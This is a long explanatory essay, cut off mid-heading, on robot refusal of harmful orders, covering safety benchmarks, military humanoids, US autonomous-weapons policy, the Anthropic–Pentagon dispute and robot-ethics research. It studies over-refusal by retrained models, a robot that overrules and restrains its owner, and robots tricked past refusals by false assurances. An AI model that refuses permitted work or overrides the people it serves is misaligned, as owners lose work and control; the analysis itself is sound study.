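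*RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger retraining effort with a clearer drawback. Nobody can ethically film robots injuring people, so the researchers used image and video generators to add dangers to footage of real robot arms, such as a blade near a human hand or a sink about to overflow. They gave thirteen models the first image and an instruction for each of 1,200 dangerous scenes. Ten models moved in every scene, and the other three moved in 95.67% to 99.92% of them.

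These figures sound worse than they are because of how the researchers defined an unsafe response. Write $a_{t,j}$ for the $j$-th of the six main numbers that describe the model's planned movement at step $t$. The response was unsafe if

$$\max_{t,j}\,|a_{t,j}| \geq 0.01,$$

which means that any movement beyond a tiny threshold counted. A robot that drew back from the hand or moved the blade out of reach would have been as unsafe by this measure as one that cut somebody. Action models produce movements whenever they run, so near-total failure was almost guaranteed for any model that hadn't learned to stand still. All 1,200 scenes were dangerous, too, so a robot with a flat battery would have had a perfect score. The test does establish that the models don't stop for danger. How often they would have hurt anyone is a different matter. One of the models at 100% was $\pi_0$, which committed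 to the harm in only 61% of the runs in Chen and colleagues' simulation, though the scenes were different.

Yin and colleagues then retrained one of the models, World Guidance, on 6,000 ordinary demonstrations and 6,000 dangerous scenes in which the correct response was to stay still. Its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. After retraining, the rate was 0.5% for scenes with a hand and 18.0% for scenes with objects that might fall, where the danger is less obvious from the instruction.

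On one set of ordinary tasks, the retrained model's success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1%. Its rate for picking up a drinks can fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, but its rate for opening and closing drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%. On two other sets of tasks, its success rate fell by two to three percentage points, although the paper's supplement gives a small increase for one of them. Some of the new failures may have happened because the model stopped when there was no danger. Testing it on harmless scenes that resembled the dangerous ones would have shown whether it had learned to recognise danger or had just become more likely to stop.

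The measured side effects of refusal training also depend on the test. Shayegani and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of refusing to mark a location, together with harmless requests and ordinary locating tasks. On the robot-safety requests, which weren't part of the training, its refusal rate for locations rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. It refused 97.2% of the requests that targeted a human, but only 59.0% of those that targeted the robot itself. Its ability to locate objects was unchanged, but its refusals on a separate test of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. Training it with refusals in text only made it slightly less likely to refuse a request for a location than before any retraining, so developers apparently have to teach refusal in the form of output that the robot will use.

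Refusing a task at the start is also easier than stopping partway through. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes an experiment where one model began a forbidden task, then handed control to another that had learned to avoid it. Some models that never turned on the stove when they were in control from the start did so every time they took over halfway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. A robot pouring from a full kettle over someone's lap can't safely let go or freeze. Evaluators should therefore include cases where the danger appears after the robot has started.

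*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong approach for systems that act. In its account, refusal works for text because the harm is in the text itself, but an action is harmful when the system exceeds the authority it was given, and the model's inputs don't contain that information. The paper concludes that training can't make such a system safe, and that something has to check each action at the point where it takes effect. The argument fits the hospital robot well, since the same change to a ventilator may be right if a doctor orders it and deadly if a visitor does. It fits the knife and the baby less well, because both are in view, and retraining reduced harm on such tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%. Refusal training seems worth having for visible dangers, provided the designer adds other safeguards for dangers the robot can't see.

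### How to read tests of harmful orders

Tests of planners and tests of action models measure different steps between an order and the robot's action. Nakao and Takemoto's 54.4% is the rate at which planners accepted harmful orders in a simulation where every valid command worked. If a planner with that rate controlled an arm that completed 46% of its tasks, as the real arm did with harmless ones, and the two rates were independent, the robot would carry out about a quarter of the harmful orders ($0.544 \times 0.46 \approx 0.25$). The tasks were too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows why a planner's violation rate shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which a robot would do harm. It also shows that part of the present protection comes from robots' clumsiness, which their makers are working to eliminate. A designer who relies on the planner to refuse must also make sure that every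 order passes through it, because the action model probably won't refuse.

Of the robot tests, only Chen and colleagues' involved a physical robot. Their simulation agreed with the real arm, which is encouraging for the other simulated results, but they tested only one model, on a fixed table, with a supervisor at the emergency stop. The hospital planners worked from a written description of the room rather than camera images. They also ran with extended reasoning switched off in nearly all cases. Many newer models can reason at length before they answer, which might make them refuse more often, but VisionReasoner's record suggests that good reasoning doesn't always carry over to the output.

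None of the studies measured killing. The hospital violations include showing a patient's records on a television, and the harmful tasks for the real arm include throwing away valuables. A robot that does these things on request has a serious fault, but we can infer little from that about whether it would follow an order to kill. Someone assessing that risk needs separate results for potentially fatal orders, weighted by who will be near the robot. For a ward with patients on life support, the results on medical devices matter most. No test had a robot overpower an adult who fought back, so we can't tell from these studies whether existing action models have the skill to do it.

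Adding harmless controls is the easiest way to improve a test that lacks them. A useful report would give the success rate on each harmful task beside the rate on its harmless twin, and how far the robot got in unfinished runs. If an AI model is the judge, people should also check a good sample of its verdicts. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 responses by hand and found the judge's scores consistent with their own, but models from one company wrote and validated the orders and judged the responses, so the same blind spots could have affected every stage.

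These studies mostly used direct orders from someone who made no effort to get around a refusal. Deliberate attacks on safeguards can make a system comply with orders it would otherwise refuse, so the refusal rate from a test using only direct orders is best treated as an upper limit.

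## Examine who deploys the robot and under what rules

The developers of the models in those tests presumably didn't want them to hurt anyone. But an army that wants an armed robot can choose or commission software that accepts the order. According to the counterpoint, how much harm a robot does depends much more on decisions like these than on its intelligence. An American start-up preparing a humanoid robot for war offers a way to test this claim.

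### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation Future Industries, founded in San Francisco in 2024, makes a man-sized humanoid called the Phantom MK-1. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* that the company sells to both factories and armies. Phantoms have loaded and unloaded racks for a car manufacturer, and customers lease them for $100,000 each per year. Foundation collects data in places like warehouses and shipyards and uses it to train the robots for war zones. The argument from general intelligence would predict this plan, since it relies on peaceful skills being useful in war. So far, only the company has claimed that these skills transfer well.

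Press accounts give the same figure for what the US military is paying, but differ on whether it covers one contract or several. *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, a Ukrainian article from bzh.life based on TIME's reporting, mentions research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force worth $24 million in total. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* describes a single deal for the same amount. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) called the contract recent in September, but Foundation already had the money by spring. All three articles are almost certainly referring to the same $24 million. At the company's lease price, that would pay for 240 robots for a year, which is modest for a weapons programme.

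In February 2026, Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, which it calls the first operational use of humanoids in a war zone. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, which draws on a Euronews Next interview, reports that they did logistics and reconnaissance at an undisclosed location. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* describes the Phantoms on trial there as armed, but the more detailed accounts mention only logistics and reconnaissance. In July, Pathak said tests with weapons could begin in 2027.

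Foundation is open about wanting to arm the robot. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran, wants it to use any weapon that a human can, so that armies can equip it from their existing stocks. According to bzh.life, the MK-1 can already handle pistols, shotguns and rifles such as the M-16. The company has also been preparing a trial in which Marines would teach the robots to place explosives on doors. It promises that a human will approve any attack, but this is hard to assess before an armed version exists, and an army that bought the robots might set its own rules.

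LeBlanc's aim supports the argument from general intelligence in one respect. According to Weld, the danger of AI lies in its effectors. A robot vacuum cleaner can't pick up a rifle, however clever it is, but a robot with hands good enough for human tools could use every weapon designed for human hands.

Foundation's forecasts deserve caution. By Pathak's count, it had deployed about 10 robots by September 2026. It had once aimed to build 10,000 by the end of that year, a goal he now calls "pretty ambitious". Its factory can make 300 to 500 a year, but in July he gave a target of at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. Reports of the MK-1's payload range from 25 to 40 kilograms. Pathak's previous company, Synapse, went bankrupt in 2024, and Semafor reports that its creditors and users are still fighting for millions of dollars. ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026)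 reports that Eric Trump, the US president's son, has invested in Foundation and advises it.

The slow progress is evidence about how easy it is to make a humanoid kill. Foundation wants an armed robot, controls the software and has military funding, yet two years after its founding, its weapons tests had not yet begun. The experts TIME consulted say the robot is heavy and expensive, needs regular charging, and has about 20 motors, any of which could fail. Nobody knows how well it would work in mud, dust and rain. In the terms used earlier for how hard it is to redirect a robot, $D_{\text{skill}}$ is large for soldiering, even if it is small for killing someone who can't resist.

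### The pledge of October 2022

Six other robot makers had already promised not to do what Foundation is doing. In October 2022 they published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, led the effort.

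Fortune (2022) reports that the companies promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would try to keep customers from adding weapons, but ZME Science points out that they did not explain how. The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws, so police could keep using Spot in dangerous situations.

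The letter gives some support to both sides of the dispute. ANYbotics' copy, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, describes the new robots as easier to operate, more autonomous and more adaptable than earlier ones, and concedes that untrustworthy people could misuse them. The makers therefore connect the danger with the robots' generality, but their proposed remedy addresses only how the robots are deployed, not what they can do.

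When The Robot Report reprinted the letter, it noted that armed versions of some signatories' robots had appeared in videos before its release. Users had modified Spot, among other robots, without permission. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" and called for laws against misuse. These cases show that a maker's good intentions don't stop an owner from arming a robot. They also show why a robot's ability to refuse harmful orders is an incomplete safeguard. If someone has fixed a weapon to the robot's back, the robot may only need to walk, and its planner would have no reason to refuse an order to go somewhere.

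The pledge is voluntary and covers only the six companies that signed it. XPENG, EngineAI and Agile Robots weren't among them, and Foundation didn't exist yet. One signatory, Open Robotics, is best known for the Robot Operating System, free software that anyone can download, so it has little power over what users build with it. The pledge may make armed robots rarer by keeping established companies out of the business, but buyers can still get them elsewhere.

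Governments are also creating incentives in the other direction. In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models to build a domestic industry that it considers critical to "dominating on the battlefield", Hindustan Times reports. Through 2028, a robot counts as foreign unless American parts make up more than 65% of its total cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Companies that make humanoids for warehouses are now part of military planning, even if they don't want to be.

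### Drones kill more with less intelligence

Drones do most of the killing by robots in current wars, and most of them can do little else. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Casualties include the wounded, and wartime estimates are rough, but humanoid robots cause nowhere near as many. Ukraine turned to drones because they were cheap and it had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia.

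Most of these machines also leave the choice of target to a person. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator. Activists cited by the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armed drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widespread. A drone pilot supplies the judgement that the drone lacks, much as Agar says people have always supplied the agency for computers.

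This looks like strong support for the counterpoint, but the comparison has a flaw. The number of people a type of robot kills is roughly

$$H = n \times u \times k,$$

where $n$ is the number of robots in use, $u$ the share that people send to attack, and $k$ the average number of deaths each attacking robot causes. Drones have an enormous $n$ and a high $u$. For Phantom, $n$ is about 10 and $u$ is apparently zero, so $H$ would be zero however intelligent it was. The comparison shows that people can kill on a large scale with robots of narrow ability. It can't show how much intelligence would add if armies deployed both kinds in equal numbers.

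Intelligence may also affect $n$ and $u$. People will buy more copies of a robot that can do more jobs, and an army is more likely to use a weapon that can find its own way through a building. Greater ability is one of the reasons people deploy a machine, so deployment and intelligence should not be weighed separately as rival explanations.

An AI bent on destruction would have little reason to prefer humanoids to drones, which are faster, or nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful. Pathak and others who sell humanoids have a commercial interest in this argument because it makes their products seem less dangerous by comparison, but it is a good argument about mass killing. It is weaker about killing one person indoors. Foundation, for example, doesn't expect humanoids to replace drones but markets them for places that drones can't reach, such as bunkers. A household robot has the same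 advantage because it is already inside the house, and its owner doesn't have to buy a weapon that might attract attention.

### Would armed robots save lives?

Supporters of armed robots argue that a destroyed robot leaves no grieving family. Remote strikes already reduce the danger to pilots and aircrews, and a robot that places explosives on a door spares a Marine from doing it. Pathak also argues that robots could be more precise. Instead of bombing a building, he says, an army could send humanoids "to actually walk inside that building and go directly to the target".

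The benefit of using a robot depends on what the army would have done otherwise. If it would have dropped a bomb, a robot might well spare the neighbours. If it would have sent soldiers, the robot would need to be at least as good as they are at telling a combatant from a frightened civilian, and a robot that still struggles with unfamiliar places probably isn't. If it would have called off the attack because the risk to its own soldiers was too high, using the robot could lead to deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

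Experts cited in TIME's article fear exactly this, that robot soldiers will lower the political and ethical barriers to starting a conflict. Precision and lower barriers pull in opposite directions, and a simple model shows how they combine. Suppose an army would carry out $n_b$ bombings without robots, each killing $d_b$ bystanders on average, or $n_r$ robot raids, each killing $d_r$. The robots reduce the total number of bystanders killed only if

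$$n_r d_r < n_b d_b, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{n_r}{n_b} < \frac{d_b}{d_r}.$$

If a robot raid kills a quarter as many bystanders as a bombing, replacing bombings with raids saves bystanders' lives as long as it leads to fewer than four times as many attacks. No good figures exist for either ratio, since no army has carried out such raids. But the two sides of the debate are partly describing the same effect. Robots lower the barriers to war because they protect the soldiers of the army that has them, so an army can't have that protection without some of that risk.

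Experience with AI that helps select targets gives some reason for concern. The Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (WTOP News, 2026) describes how American technology companies helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon. The number of civilians killed there also soared, raising fears that the tools had contributed. It's impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether they did, because the war itself was so intense. Still, a tool that finds targets faster can increase the number of attacks even if it makes each one more accurate.

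Critics also worry about who would be to blame, as Sparrow did with his imagined aircraft, and a humanoid adds more people who might be responsible. If a Phantom shot a civilian, the people responsible could include the soldier who approved the shot, the engineers who trained the robot on warehouse data, and someone who hacked it. Foundation's promise of human approval would help, because it would usually identify who made the decision. It would help less if the soldier had two seconds to decide and could rely only on the robot's description.

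### What the American rules require

The text of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't support the claim, often made in press reports, that American policy already requires human approval for every attack. For example, bzh.life reports that current Pentagon protocols let automated systems engage only after a person gives permission, and in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

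US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It sets out how officials can approve such weapons, so it does not prohibit them. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them and time the shot itself.

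The main categories work as follows.

| System | Who selects the target | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed robot | Nobody | None; the directive doesn't apply |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | None |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends bases, crewed vehicles or military robots against incoming objects | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | None |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The weapon | Before formal development and again before use |

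Three senior officials must agree at each of the two reviews. Before development, they verify that the weapon is designed to keep attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and to break off or request further input from the operator if it can't. Before use, they verify, among other things, that tests have covered realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

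The unarmed Phantom robots in Ukraine would fall outside the directive. If the US military armed them and a soldier selected every target, they would count as semi-autonomous and would need ordinary testing and a legal review, but not the senior review. Requiring human approval, as Foundation promises, thus restrains the robot but also makes it easier to deploy. Phantom would need the senior review if Foundation added a mode meant to let it select targets itself.

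Before an autonomous weapon goes into use, the directive also requires the military to show that it can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Easy reprogramming is a safety feature here, although the experiment with Walter treated it as a weakness. The directive guards against that weakness by requiring protection against tampering and intruders. A designer wants a robot that only authorised people can change quickly, and that depends on control over access, however intelligent the robot is.

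Safety also means something different in the directive than it does for a kitchen robot. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. It explicitly doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. A designer can usually accept a kitchen robot that stops whenever it is unsure, even though this will annoy its owner.

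Experts on the policy have been correcting the misreading for years. Before the 2023 edition, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the rules neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy at the Pentagon, later called the requirement a myth in the subtitle of *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the new edition kept the 2012 phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement without clarifying it. Because the phrase is vague, a commander who approves each shot and one who activates a weapon and lets it search an area for an hour could both claim to have exercised appropriate judgement.

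American practice may be stricter than the rule. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. But that could change without a change in the rule. Bloomberg also found that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The new doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

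The directive is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the policy on a fixed schedule for the first time. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. An evaluator of a military robot should check which edition is in force, because a contract or press release may refer to an older one.

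### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, also centred on the rules for autonomous weapons. RedState, a conservative site, quotes the court's opinion at length in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). According to the article, Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude to develop weapons, analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes".

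The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a limit that the rules don't contain, and the gap between these positions is wider than it may look to someone who believes American policy requires a human in the loop.

In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, ordered its removal from the department's systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decision, arguing that the law was about sabotage and malicious code, whereas it openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against the company. The law covers technology that someone may manipulate to disrupt its function, and the majority held that training a model to refuse counts as such manipulation.

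ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In August, a judge in California had rejected a parallel designation under a different law, which refers to an adversary and so implies bad motives. Anthropic said it disagreed with the judges' ruling and was considering further review.

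The case matters to robot designers because one person may see a refusal as a safeguard and another may see it as a defect. A robot that stops mid-mission is a real problem for its commander, and the Pentagon's doubts about whether Claude would work as expected during operations weren't absurd. But a supplier that removed every refusal to satisfy one customer would have nothing left to protect others if someone worse obtained the model. The ruling concerned whose products the Pentagon may exclude. It neither ordered Anthropic to change Claude nor barred the rest of the government from using it.

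The company's refusal also could not keep the military from building autonomous weapons with other suppliers' models. Like the 2022 pledge, one maker's restraint affects who supplies the technology more than whether anyone does. Only a rule that binds all suppliers or all armies could do more to keep these weapons from being built.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed such a rule for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already limits mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

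Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries favoured such rules, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the procedure. Ukraine, where both sides now fight with drones and Foundation tested its robots, either supported a new protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

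The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations, so the obstacle is more the procedure, which gives the main military powers a veto, than a lack of support.

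The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. People disagree about whether a machine that selects its own targets can meet these duties, and whether a commander can meet them on its behalf without knowing exactly what it will strike.

Even the strictest version of the proposed treaty would apply to weapons, so it would do little about a general-purpose robot before someone arms it. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to criminal groups unless states prohibit them. A ban might keep purpose-built weapons scarce, but a criminal could still buy an ordinary humanoid robot and give it a gun. Preventing that would fall to ordinary criminal law, which already forbids murder by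 any means but deters people only as far as they expect to be caught.

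## Decide whether the robot should have ethics of its own

Criminal law can punish an owner who orders a humanoid robot to attack someone, but only afterwards. The robot's designer can decide in advance how it will respond to such an order. The designer could build a robot that weighs right and wrong itself, or one that generally follows orders but may refuse some. A third option is to limit the robot's speed, force and tasks, give it no moral reasoning, and leave the ethics to the people who make, sell and use it. These options overlap, and they differ mainly in how much the robot has to understand and how much it may do on its own judgement.

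### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a well-known ethical layer for military robots with support from the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
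2. It checks a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If any of them applies, the robot holds its fire.
3. It checks a list of obligations to attack. If none applies, the robot holds its fire.
4. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to bystanders within a limit. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

Write $F_1, \dots, F_m$ for the prohibitions and $O_1, \dots, O_n$ for the obligations, each true if it applies. The two lists then allow an attack only if

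$$\neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m)\ \land\ (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n).$$

If nobody has entered an obligation, the second bracket is false and the robot can't fire at all.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one mission, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside the permitted zone. Its control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a point to release a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

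The limit on harm to bystanders came from a table that pairs the military importance of a target with an acceptable level of damage. The group invented the values for the demonstration, and the table permits high damage for the most important targets. The search begins with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that stays within the limit. In the invented data, the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and a missile only within 20, though the missile was much less likely to destroy the convoy. Because the bomb stayed within the limit, the search never reached the missile, which an army lawyer would probably question.

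So people make most of the moral decisions in advance, when they write the constraints and fill in the table. Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of his 2009 book, describes the governor as one of four design choices. Another, ethical behavioural control, is meant to keep unlawful actions out of the robot's options from the start. Communications of the ACM describes a companion module, the responsibility advisor, which includes an override. Changing a constraint that comes from the laws of war requires special permission with two keys. These precautions help a commander who wants to obey the law, but an army that wanted to attack civilians could leave out the constraint against it.

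### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure who someone is. Designers can leave out fear and anger. A robot may eventually have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before it fires. It also needn't share the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot in a unit with human soldiers could also report what they do.

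To compare robots with human soldiers, Arkin uses a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

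These figures are bad, but they leave out half of the comparison. Suppose that soldiers unlawfully kill $m$ civilians out of anger or panic and $e_s$ by mistake, and that robots in their place would kill none out of anger and $e_r$ by mistake. The robots do better only if

$$e_r - e_s < m.$$

The survey gives some evidence about $m$, though it mostly covers kicks and broken property. Nobody knows $e_r$. The "daunting problems remaining" that Arkin himself lists include telling combatants from civilians, turning the laws of war into a form machines can use, and making clear who is responsible.

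He also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed this finding. If it is roughly right, it counts against him too, because reluctance to kill has spared people whom a robot would have shot.

Other critics think a low error rate wouldn't be enough. Besides his argument about responsibility, Sparrow objects that sending machines to kill people disrespects their humanity. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that an artificial agent can't act for the right reasons, since it doesn't experience its situation as a person does. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports a less demanding definition from Beavers, who counts anything that does the right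 thing as a moral agent, however it comes to do so, and puts responsible agents in a separate category. A civilian in the robot's path mostly needs it to do the right thing, whatever its reasons. The objection about reasons matters more when someone proposes to hold the robot responsible.

### Orders that a robot should decline

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked together at Tufts University, studied how a robot should decide whether to accept an order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions:

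1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. Permissibility: the task breaks no moral or social rule.

A robot that lacks the knowledge, the ability or the time is failing, not refusing. The condition about social role depends on who is speaking, and only the one about permissibility looks at what the order would do. Their program combines role and permissibility in one rule:

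$$\text{obl}(\alpha, \varphi)\ \land\ \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha, \neg\varphi)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{goal}(\alpha, \varphi).$$

In words, the robot $\alpha$ adopts the task $\varphi$ as a goal if it has an obligation to do the task and no permission to leave it undone. In the program, the robot had this permission only if the task might harm someone, including the robot itself.

In the demonstration, a Nao robot on a table sat down and stood up when a person told it to. Near the edge, the person told it to walk forward, and it declined because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that this was unsafe. The person promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked off the table into the person's arms. The programmers had allowed exceptions to the rule about edges, and the promise to catch the robot counted as one.

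The robot couldn't check whether the promise was true. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz call the robot credulous and admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. Someone who wants a robot to hurt another person can offer reassurance just as easily. A robot should therefore accept an explanation only if it can verify the explanation or if a false one would do little harm.

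The condition about social role is easier to defend. Briggs and Scheutz imagine a care robot that takes an elderly woman to a park, where she falls asleep on a bench. A passing prankster orders it to fetch him a pizza, and a robot that obeyed everyone would leave her there alone. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* similarly tells people who fear disobedient robots that software that obeyed everyone would cause a destructive mess. It also notes that the Nao reversed two of Asimov's laws by putting its own safety before an order. But checking who is speaking would not stop a murderous owner, whose role entitles him to give orders. Only the check on permissibility could stop him, and in the demonstration this covered little more than walking off an edge or into an obstacle.

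### A robot that overrules its owner

Refusal costs something whenever the robot is wrong, and it will often be wrong because harmful orders are rare. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is harmful, and that the robot refuses 95% of the harmful orders and 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are made up, but the pattern isn't sensitive to them. The share of refusals that are justified is

$$p = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.005,$$

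or about one in 210. Let $H$ be the harm that a justified refusal prevents and $L$ the loss from a mistaken one. Refusing is worthwhile on average if $pH > (1-p)L$, which here means that $H$ must be more than about 210 times $L$. If $H$ is a death and $L$ is an owner who has to fetch his own knife, the robot should refuse. If the mistaken refusal delays a patient's oxygen, $L$ may be a death as well, and the same robot would do more harm than good.

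The loss also depends on what the robot does besides declining. A robot that declines and tells someone leaves the owner free to do the job himself or find help. A robot that acts against its owner's wishes can do much more harm, like the imagined home robot that pinned an innocent husband to the floor. When the owner does intend murder, most of the benefit of refusal comes from the robot not helping, and a designer can get that benefit without ever letting the robot restrain a person or lock a door.

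Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, give two cases where it is doubtful that a machine should even refuse. In one, a car won't start because its breathalyser detects alcohol, and the driver is a woman trying to escape a violent partner. In the other, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Both are good arguments against letting a machine enforce sobriety, but they are less relevant to an order to kill, because almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, while serving the wine is open to dispute. A robot could refuse only in clear cases and otherwise bring the wine, as a considerate relative usually would.

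A robot's refusal may also change its owner's mind. Briggs and Scheutz told adults to order a Nao robot to knock down three towers made of cans, one of which it had just finished building. When the robot obeyed without protest, everyone had it knock that tower down. When it protested, and finally knelt and sobbed, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. The other 11 kept ordering until the robot gave in at the fourth order. A protest like this could give an angry person time to reconsider, but it is unlikely to stop a determined one, and a company could use the same kind of persuasion to sell things to lonely customers. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore treat when a robot should refuse and how it should phrase the refusal as separate problems.

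### Winfield's change of mind

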